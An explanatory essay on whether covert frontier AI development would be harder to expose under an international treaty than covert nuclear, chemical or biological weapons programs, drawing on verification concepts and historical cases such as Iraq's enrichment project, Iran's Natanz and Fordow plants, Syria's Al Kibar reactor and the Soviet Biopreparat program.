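# Is covert AI development harder to expose than covert nuclear or chemical weapons programs?

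## What it means to expose a secret program

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit or give up certain weapons, and some states have secretly broken them. Since 1945, inspectors and intelligence services have searched for secret nuclear and chemical weapons programs, with mixed results. Governments and researchers now discuss agreements to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which would face the same problem. A state might sign one and then run a covert program, secretly doing work it had promised either to declare or not to do. Researchers disagree about whether other states could find a covert AI program as easily as a covert nuclear or chemical weapons program.

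The answer affects whether a treaty is worth negotiating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recounts that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans such weapons, only after they had solved the problem of checking compliance, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to endanger them seriously. Harack and colleagues doubt that states would be as unconcerned about secret violations involving AI, because so much military and economic power may depend on it.

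### A bomb, a nerve agent and an AI model

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting it is the hard part. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, so a state that takes the uranium route builds an enrichment plant, usually halls of fast-spinning centrifuges, to raise that share. A state that takes the plutonium route needs a reactor, which turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant, which separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. The final product is an explosive device with a metal core. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear work, measures fissile material in "significant quantities". Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines one as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. That amount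 is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

A chemical weapon is a toxic compound, such as mustard gas or the nerve agent sarin, together with the shell, bomb or sprayer that delivers it. Chemists make the compound from precursors, and governments control trade in the more worrying ones. These precursors are the scarce input, but they are only relatively scarce because many are also used to make pesticides, plastics or inks. The main facility is a chemical plant, which can look much like a civilian one from the outside.

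A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. Harack and colleagues list three ingredients for building one: data, such as text; algorithms, the code that turns data into a model; and compute, the computing power that does the calculation. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Compute comes from AI chips, processors specialised for training and running models, which are the scarce physical input. A developer installs tens of thousands of them in a data center, a building with heavy power and cooling equipment, and runs them together for weeks or months to complete a training run. The developer then adjusts the model's behavior and puts it to use, often on the same chips. The final product is a file of numbers that fits on a few storage drives.

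Since developers use several kinds of AI chip, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. They count the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. As of 2024 the most powerful models had taken roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a cluster of 10,000 would need

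10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about a month. The largest runs have since grown well beyond this.

### Noticing, explaining and proving

To expose a program, somebody has to notice that something exists, establish what it is for, and prove it well enough that others will act. An investigator can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the next.

Noticing a secret program depends on signatures, which are observable traces of an activity, such as heat, power use, emissions, purchases and staff movements. A satellite image of a new windowless building beside a large substation is a signature, but it is weak evidence on its own because many lawful buildings look like that.

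Purpose is harder to establish when the same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden uses without visible change. All three technologies have this problem to some degree. For example, centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The problem may be worse with AI. Harack and colleagues point out that satellites can show the rough scale of a data center, and other sources can give an approximate idea of the hardware inside, but neither reveals what the chips are computing.

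Proving a violation is partly political. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), written for the US Congress, divides treaty verification into steps. Monitoring systems collect data, analysts use the data to work out what the other country is doing, and political leaders evaluate whether those activities amount to a violation. The leaders then choose a response, which can range from a quiet question to leaving the treaty. The evaluation is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because some ambiguity nearly always remains after the analysis and somebody has to decide how much to tolerate.

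A government may also know about a secret program and be unable to show that it exists. Evidence from a spy or an intercepted message can reveal its source, so the government has a reason to withhold it. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma, and it applies to a hidden centrifuge hall as much as to a hidden data center. A program can therefore remain unexposed for a treaty's purposes even after a rival's intelligence service has found it.

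### Hidden sites and misused ones

A state that wants to cheat can work at a site it never reported, or misuse a site that inspectors already visit. The IAEA calls a facility undeclared if the state had a duty to report it and did not. Diversion means moving material or equipment from a declared, permitted use to a forbidden one. A state can do this in one large removal or in many small ones that add up to a significant quantity.

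For states under full safeguards, the IAEA's definition of diversion includes removing nuclear material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need much less evidence of what the material is for. If 8 kg of plutonium has left a civilian store and the state cannot account for it, the IAEA can object without first finding a bomb workshop.

Real schemes can mix the two kinds of cheating. In one route to a bomb that the IAEA gives as an example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the separated material to metal at an undeclared location. An inspector might catch any of the three steps.

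For AI, Wasil and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs inside known data centers. The parallel with diversion is loose, because diverted plutonium has to leave storage. An operator can load a different program onto AI chips without moving them, so counting the chips would not reveal the change. A closer nuclear comparison is what the IAEA calls misuse, such as secretly placing uranium in an inspected reactor to breed plutonium.

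Inspectors looking for cheating at a declared site have a list and a set of accounts to check. To rule out undeclared sites, they have to assess the whole country. Harack and colleagues stress that it is much harder for a state to show that something does not exist than to show that it does.

The IAEA's results show that it is harder to rule out a hidden program than to confirm that declared material is in peaceful use. Its inspectors concentrated on declared sites until the 1990s, when undeclared work was discovered in some inspected states. In response, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, an extra agreement under which a state provides more information and wider access. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded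 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity. This is not evidence that the 61 were hiding anything, but it does show that establishing the absence of a hidden program takes years, even with long experience and legal access.

### Inspectors, treaty partners and satellites

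Writers on AI often say they want "an IAEA for AI", then borrow examples from treaties that did not involve the IAEA. Panda and McKeon (2026) criticize this mixing in *Trust, but P(verify)* and separate two traditions.

One kind of verification is for nonproliferation, which Panda and McKeon describe as "intra-state". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which consist of accounting and inspections, to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. It works inside one country at a time and tries to detect the diversion of significant quantities early enough to matter.

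Arms control verification is "inter-state", meaning that two or more governments accept limits on weapons, agree on a way to check them, and judge each other's conduct. The methods vary by treaty. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors worked on each other's territory, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's network is used to monitor for explosions from a distance. Such agreements can require frequent routine contact. In the first 11 months of New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged over 1,700 notifications, and American teams made 16 inspections and Russian teams 17, according to the Congressional Research Service.

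The difference matters for AI because the leading developers are the United States and China, both nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty with voluntary safeguards arrangements. Each country offers a list of facilities, and the IAEA selects from it. The agency's stated aim is only to detect the withdrawal of material from the selected facilities, and it has no general task of looking for undeclared sites in either country. An AI agreement between the two would therefore be more like arms control than safeguards, even if its inspectors borrowed methods from safeguards.

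National technical means, which supplement both traditions, are the satellites, sensors and intercepts a state uses to check on another state without its help. Their great advantage is that they can find sites that nobody declared. According to Harack and colleagues, states relied on these methods alone for every nuclear arms control agreement before the INF Treaty. Formal bans on interfering with them began with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as Gleason (2020) notes. Treaties deliberately leave the term undefined to protect sources and methods, allow for new technology, and keep a would-be cheater guessing about what the other side can see.

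### Three measures of "harder"

A claim that one secret program is harder to expose than another could mean that searchers are less likely to find it (probability of detection), take longer to find it (time to detection), or are less sure of what they have found (confidence in the finding).

Probability of detection is the chance that searchers find a program of a given size within a given period. The IAEA sets some of its targets this way, requiring a certain probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a set time. A probability well below 100% can still be useful, because a state that fears early discovery may never start a program.

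Whether a covert program is detected in time depends on what the cheater can finish first. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. It would take one to three months starting from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months starting from low-enriched or natural uranium. These estimates help the agency decide how quickly it must be able to notice missing material. A related measure, breakout time, is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The detection window is a more general measure, which runs from a covert program's first observable sign to when exposure would come too late to matter.

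The United States has followed similar reasoning, calling a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Wasil and colleagues set a comparable standard for AI, under which warning should come before the cheater gains any meaningful advantage. But there is no agreed AI counterpart to the 8 kg of plutonium, so "meaningful" has no numerical definition.

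Confidence in the finding is different from probability of detection, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial buildings, and 10 of them house forbidden work. A sensor raises an alarm at 90% of the forbidden sites and 10% of the lawful ones. It will flag 9 forbidden sites and 99 lawful ones, so any single alarm has only a one in twelve chance of being right. No government would accuse a rival on that basis. Further evidence can raise that chance, but never to certainty. The IAEA promises "credible assurances" and says that absolute ones are impossible. In 1988 testimony on the INF Treaty, quoted by Harack and colleagues, US Secretary of State George Shultz said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

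Covert AI development could be harder to expose than nuclear or chemical weapons programs on some of the three measures and easier on others. A very large data center might be easy to spot during construction, but its purpose might remain in doubt for years.

### No AI treaty to learn from

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI, and the nearest diplomatic steps, two agreements between the United States and China, do not cap training runs or chip stocks. After a summit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed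 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The accord that six AI firms signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and concerns the companies' internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

No inspector has ever searched for a covert AI program under a treaty, so there is no record of real cases to compare with the nuclear and chemical ones. The comparison has to rely on parallels that fit only in part and on estimates, which can be very wide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement for one. When considering how many chips might escape the agreement's monitoring, a member of MIRI's team wrote "Nobody knows", then guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. By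 the arithmetic above, a covert project would need about a month to repeat a leading training run of 2024 with the low number of chips, and about 14 hours with the high number if it could gather them all in one place and keep them busy.

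## How hidden nuclear, chemical and biological programs came to light

Comparing covert AI development with nuclear programs requires knowing how well nuclear detection has worked, and the record is uneven. Iraq ran a secret enrichment program for nine years, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year, and neither the inspectors nor foreign intelligence services understood what was going on. A decade later, American analysts watched Iran dig the pits for an enrichment plant and gave the IAEA the coordinates before the plant had enriched any uranium.

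### Iraq before 1991

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the attack had made them turn to secret uranium enrichment, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) by Davis and Kay, two of those inspectors.

Their main method was electromagnetic isotope separation. A machine fires charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends their paths. The lighter uranium-235 atoms turn slightly more sharply than the uranium-238 atoms, so a collector can catch them separately. In Iraq's larger machines, which had a turning radius of about a meter, the two beams ended up little more than a centimeter apart. A plant needs dozens of these separators, each with an enormous magnet. The United States had used the method for its first atomic bombs and then abandoned it for a more efficient one.

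Iraqi scientists began developing the machines in 1982 at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research center. IAEA inspectors went there twice a year, but the facilities they saw took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Their job was to check declared nuclear material, which did not include inspecting the other buildings. The agency could demand a special inspection but had never done so, and no government had given it evidence that would justify one in Iraq. Iraqi staff also cheated at the inspected reactors, where they put uranium into a display model of a fuel bundle and secretly made about 3 grams of plutonium. This was far too little for a weapon, but it clearly broke the rules.

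Intelligence services missed Iraq's electromagnetic project largely because they did not expect any country to choose a method that the Americans had dropped. The equipment was ordinary laboratory and industrial goods that no export rules covered. European foundries made rough castings of the iron magnet cores without learning what they were for. Davis and Kay suspect that politics also contributed to the failure, since Washington was leaning toward Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War.

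The project came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Allied planners had listed a complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. An American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out. The allies concluded that the site was important and flattened it in heavy raids without knowing what it was for.

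The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear work and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found stripped buildings and burned records. But the inspectors noticed that Tarmiya had used a huge amount of electricity, which did not fit Iraq's explanation that the site made transformers. During their visit, a defector left the country and described an enormous electromagnetic enrichment project. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. Veterans of the wartime American program also studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya.

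The second team looked for the discs. Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and it was empty when they got in. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another camp. Guards stopped them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove around the camp and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. The discs were magnets, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Documents inspectors seized in Baghdad that September showed that Iraq had also been designing a bomb.

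When the war began, Iraq was running only 8 of the 70 main separators planned for Tarmiya, and they had made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%. At full capacity, the plant could have supplied enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having the material for a first bomb. The program was exposed before it could produce a bomb, but not by safeguards or peacetime intelligence.

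### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and the group has been credited with discovering it ever since. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis rejects this account in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He cites reporting from December 2002 that American analysts had spent about a year studying the site with satellite images and information on Iran's purchases, and that the IAEA had received its coordinates about six months earlier. Lewis believes somebody leaked the finding to the exiles, who then got the details wrong. They described a plant for making reactor fuel, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, an analysis of commercial satellite images, identified the site as most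 likely a centrifuge plant.

Some of Lewis's evidence comes from officials who had a reason to avoid looking surprised. But the coordinates are hard to dismiss, because the head of the IAEA confirmed the six-month figure. Lewis also cites a published account that in the 1990s American intelligence recruited a member of the Khan network, the smuggling ring that supplied Iran's centrifuge technology. If that account is correct, the satellite analysts already knew roughly what to look for.

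IAEA inspectors had not found Natanz, but Iran was not yet obliged to tell them about it, because the rule that applied to it at the time required a state to report a new facility only six months before nuclear material went in. Iran's clear breach was at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where it had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium since 1999. Iranian officials said that no undeclared material had been there, delayed the inspectors' visit and renovated the building. The IAEA's samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, as New Paradigms Forum recounts. Inspectors collect such particles by wiping surfaces with filter paper, and a laboratory measures their isotope ratios. The method is very sensitive, but it cannot always identify who enriched the uranium. The IAEA later judged that most of the highly enriched traces had probably arrived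 on imported Pakistani components.

Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders publicly denounced it. A senior US official said that Iran had disclosed the plant only because it knew that American intelligence had found it. Common Dreams (2009) disputes this, arguing that US intelligence did not know why Iran had come forward and that a reduced fear of American attack is a better explanation. Either way, foreign intelligence services knew about Fordow before the inspectors did.

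### The reactor at Al Kibar and its fuel

Syria built a reactor for making plutonium at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. The first clue was Syria's cooperation with North Korea. CIA director Michael Hayden said American intelligence had known of it since the late 1990s, in remarks published in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). Satellite images later showed a large cube-shaped building, and then a cooling station by the river.

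Early evidence that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar was suggestive but not conclusive (Oleson, 2019, *The Destruction of Al Kibar*). In March 2007, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna residence of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and copied files from a computer. The files included photographs taken inside the Al Kibar building, which convinced Israel that it housed a reactor, and Israel bombed it that September. Ground-level pictures were useful because a satellite could have photographed an exposed reactor vessel, but not one under a roof (Institute for Science and International Security, 2007).

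Many outsiders remained unconvinced. They included Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, according to the nuclear security nonprofit NTI. In April 2008 American officials released photographs of apparent reactor parts and of extra outer walls being built around them. Syria leveled the site and never fully answered the IAEA's questions. In 2011, four years after the building was destroyed, the agency concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

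The fuel stayed hidden much longer. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government opened suspect sites to inspectors. Samples from 2024 had already revealed particles of processed natural uranium at one of three places linked to the reactor (Arms Control Association, 2025). In a letter of 17 July 2026, the government disclosed a site that the IAEA had never known about. Inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Of this, 55 tonnes were in finished fuel rods (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*). Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself at another plant that it should have declared (Murphy, 2026).

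The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so the hoard came to about seven. Turning it into weapons material would have required a reactor and a reprocessing plant. No inspector saw this fuel supply for nineteen years after the bombing, even though it belonged to the most closely studied building in Syria. Uranium metal is easier to hide than a reactor because it can be stored in boxes behind a wall, while a reactor needs cooling water and a large structure.

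### Chemical weapons: use, samples and an insider

Chemical programs had fewer inspectors to evade because the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect only in 1997. Iraq made its agents in the 1980s at a complex it called a pesticide establishment, and exposed the program by using them. Iran complained of gas attacks, and in March 1984 experts sent by the United Nations identified mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun in battlefield samples. A state that uses a secret weapon can expect to lose the secret, but only after it has built the weapon.

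After the 1991 war, UN inspectors could search for what Iraq still concealed. Iraq declared a large chemical arsenal, but until 1995 it denied having made VX, a more lethal nerve agent, or having any biological weapons program. Inspectors exposed the biological program mainly by tracing purchases. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrient medium for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraqi officials could not account for it. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to producing biological agents. A month later, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected, and Iraq conceded that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

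Syria's chemical arsenal was already known by 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American strikes. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it was unclear whether it had declared everything. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, found traces of agents that Syria had not mentioned, and interviews revealed further gaps. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. In April 2017, three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country, its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The inspectors had known for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not say what was missing or where it was. They got freer access only after Assad's fall.

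Soviet chemists began work in the early 1970s on the nerve agents later called Novichok, and the program stayed secret for about twenty years. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the main laboratory, described it in a Moscow newspaper, and the authorities arrested him. His job had been to check whether foreign spies could pick up chemical traces escaping from the laboratory, so he knew how little there was to detect. Outside governments had little chance of finding the program without an insider. No treaty in force at the time banned making such weapons. Most people first heard the name Novichok in 2018, when Russian agents used one of the compounds against a former spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury.

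### The Soviet biological program

Biological weapons programs leave the weakest signatures of the three. Germs multiply, so a state does not need to stockpile scarce material, and the fermenters that grow them also make vaccines and animal feed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that developed biological weapons under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

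An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people downwind. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that explanation plausible well into the 1980s. The doubt ended in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain. Soviet hosts still denied everything to the American and British experts who toured several of the sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program the next year. The Soviet Union had violated a treaty it had joined, on an enormous scale, for some sixteen years, and even a fatal leak into a large city had not been enough to prove it.

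### What gave them away

The table's figures are approximate because construction dates are often uncertain and governments tend to learn of a program before they say so. Each figure measures the time until outsiders had convincing evidence, whether that evidence was secret or public.

| What was hidden | For about how long | What first exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | 9 years (1982–1991) | Defector, with postwar inspections and reconnaissance photographs |
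| Iran's plant at Natanz | 1–2 years of construction | Satellite images and procurement intelligence |
| Iran's tests at Kalaye Electric | 4 years (1999–2003) | Environmental samples, after a tip |
| Iran's plant at Fordow | 2–3 years | Intelligence, by methods never fully disclosed |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | 6 years (2001–2007) | Links to North Korea, satellite images, then stolen photographs |
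| Syria's reactor fuel | At least 19 years (to 2026) | Disclosure by a new government |
| Iraq's chemical weapons | 3 years (1981–1984) | Use in battle |
| Iraq's biological weapons | 10 years (1985–1995) | Procurement records, then a defector |
| Novichok agents | 20 years (early 1970s–1992) | Insider |
| Gaps in Syria's chemical declaration | From months to more than a decade (since 2013) | Inspectors' samples and interviews |
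| Soviet biological weapons | 16 years (1973–1989) | Defector, after an accident raised suspicion |

Routine inspections found none of the secret nuclear plants. Inspectors did well after someone told them where to look, or after a lost war or a change of government gave them access. Satellites were best at detecting large construction projects, and insiders mattered most where there was little to photograph.

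*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a review of nuclear verification since the 1960s, found that inspectors working under the IAEA's original comprehensive agreements repeatedly failed to notice undeclared sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. They also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. Baker counts two exceptions. The first inspections in North Korea, in 1992, revealed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA also identified a bombed building in Syria as a probable reactor, though only years after the attack.

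The negotiators of those agreements had assumed that intelligence services would find secret sites and report them, that few states could build a whole fuel cycle alone, and that no government would let inspectors move freely around its territory. Iraq undermined the first two assumptions, and governments became more willing to accept such inspections once they saw how close Iraq had come to a bomb. The IAEA still depends on intelligence services, whose tips Baker considers irreplaceable.

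Baker's review finds a better record for the newer arrangements. In each of the three treaty families it covers (nonproliferation, US–Russian arms limits and test bans), the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure. No state is known to have even tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards. But few states have tested the newer systems. No state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while it had the Additional Protocol in force. The protocol may deter cheating, or the states that accept it may never have wanted to cheat.

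### How much could escape notice

The US National Academies' 2005 study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* reviewed the known programs and concluded that US intelligence had learned of every one fairly early, well before the country had a bomb. Its view of intelligence is more confident than the Iraqi case would suggest. American analysts had identified the main Soviet plants by 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, and had photographed Israel's Dimona reactor during construction in the late 1950s.

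This is a low bar, however. It counts Iraq as a success because governments had suspected Saddam Hussein's intentions since the late 1970s, even though they did not understand his largest enrichment project until after the war. Analysts often got the details wrong elsewhere too. They spotted China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test but thought it would not be ready for another three years. Knowing about a program did not always stop it. The United States found Pakistan's secret enrichment plant at Kahuta early and cut off aid twice in the 1970s, but Pakistan still built the bomb.

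The committee treated future hidden production very differently from hidden stocks. It gave no figure for how much new fissile material a state could make in secret, but judged that a complete covert program, from uranium to weapons, would very probably be discovered over time. That judgment assumes an agreement under which states declare all their nuclear facilities and inspectors can visit suspect ones. It is also weaker for programs that use centrifuge plants. Reprocessing plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that air samplers can detect more than 100 kilometers away, but a centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year might release a gram of uranium or less. The committee concluded that air sampling could not reliably find centrifuge plants over large areas at a reasonable cost.

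Existing stocks are easier to hide, and for these the committee did give numbers. Suppose that a country holds 100 tons of plutonium and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons, with 95% confidence. They object only if the declared amount falls more than 2 tons below their estimate. If the country leaves *h* tons out of its declaration, and the inspectors' errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that nobody objects is

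Φ((2 − *h*) ÷ 1.02),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.02 tons is the standard deviation that corresponds to a margin of 2 tons. Hiding 0.4 tons gives a 94% chance of escaping, which is the committee's own example. Hiding the full 2 tons gives only 50%, and hiding 4 tons gives less than 3%. A cautious cheat would therefore keep to about a fifth of the margin of error. But even 0.4 tons of plutonium is 50 significant quantities.

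On this basis the committee thought that Russia and the United States could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons from material accounting. Britain, France and China could each hide enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan enough for one or two. The chance of being caught would be higher than with accounting alone, since spies and defectors might also reveal a hidden store. South Africa, the best case on record, dismantled its six bombs, opened its archives and let inspectors interview its staff. The IAEA could still account for its highly enriched uranium only to within about 25 kg, roughly enough for one more bomb.

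### The programs nobody found

These tallies leave out any program that nobody has found, so they make detection look better than it was. Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs are missing. States want bombs partly for deterrence and prestige, which a secret bomb does little to provide, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons are strong for finished nuclear arsenals but weaker for programs that a state abandoned early. They are weaker still for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had strong reasons to keep secret for as long as it could.

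The durations in the table are biased in the same direction, because a program exposed after two years is more likely to be in the table than one that stays hidden for forty. A version compiled in June 2026, for example, would not have included Syria's reactor fuel.

A table of successes also leaves out false alarms. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded the next year, and its search teams found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear effort. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991, then overestimated them a decade later, when Iraq had little left to hide. An intelligence service that raises the alarm more readily will catch more real programs, but it will also accuse more innocent states.

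Secret nuclear programs may also be getting harder to expose. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that most experts think people trying to detect such programs still have a clear advantage over those hiding them. It represents this advantage in a simple model by scoring detection at 50 and evasion at 20, figures that illustrate the consensus and are not measurements. It then considers scenarios in which commercial AI and 3D printing steadily reduce the expertise and equipment a secret bomb program needs, while inspection agencies improve only in bursts after each scandal. In the more pessimistic scenarios, the advantage shrinks or disappears, and nuclear programs become harder to expose than they were in 1991 or 2002.

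## The case that AI is harder to expose

Investigators in the nuclear cases usually had something physical to look for, such as a pit dug for a centrifuge hall, a magnet on a truck or a particle of uranium on filter paper. Many writers on AI governance think that investigators looking for covert AI development would have much less evidence to work with. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that the difficulty of verification was a dominant theme in those proposing treaties or international institutions. Several of these proposals give the same reasons: AI is software, it changes quickly, outsiders cannot easily see how it works, it has both civilian and military uses, and many developers are working on it at once.

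Different writers supply different parts of the argument. In its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. Frontier AI requires no material that is scarce, controlled and detectable in tiny traces.
2. No event like a nuclear test shows that a state has succeeded.
3. A data center doing forbidden work looks like a lawful one.
4. AI chips are general-purpose, so a lawful data center can switch to forbidden work without visible change.
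5. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips, and so the size of the site, that a given capability requires.

On this view, other states would be less likely to find a covert AI program than a nuclear or chemical one, would take longer to find it, or would be less sure of what they had found.

### Materials, tests and buildings

Afina and Lewis argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that the IAEA's methods would not work for AI, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium produce "unique, measurable signatures" while AI is "essentially software-based". They overstate how effective the IAEA's sampling has been, since it worked at Kalaye Electric only after a tip. But swabbing a chip could not show that it had trained a forbidden model.

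Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, say that AI has no "excludable input", meaning one that a group of governments can keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to fade as Chinese firms catch up, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Their argument is mainly about whether governments can deny chips to a rival, rather than whether they can see what the rival has. A state could buy every chip openly and use them secretly, or smuggle them in and install them in a building that satellites can easily spot.

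The premise about test explosions comes from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, after which British and American weather planes collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted that their country had lost its monopoly until they saw other intelligence. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, defense analyst Iskander Rehman contrasts this case with AI. He uses the term "threshold observability" for the ability to tell when a rival has crossed the line that matters. For AI, that line is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field.

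Rehman expects no equivalent of the paper filters when the first superintelligence appears. Neither the United States nor China would likely know exactly when the other had reached it, or when an AI system had begun to improve itself in a sustained loop. Even the country that built the system might take time to recognize what it had, because nobody has settled which capability counts as the threshold. Governments may also know little about what private companies in their own countries have developed, whereas Cold War negotiators had detailed knowledge of both arsenals. Horowitz and Kahn add that the threshold is hard to define because the value of AI rises by degrees with its performance. Having the bomb is a yes-or-no matter, since even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

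Nuclear inspectors have also been able to use instruments to answer narrow questions without a test. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they measured the neutrons coming from a missile to tell one type from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable method for detecting a dangerous system before it does harm. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, but their techniques do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

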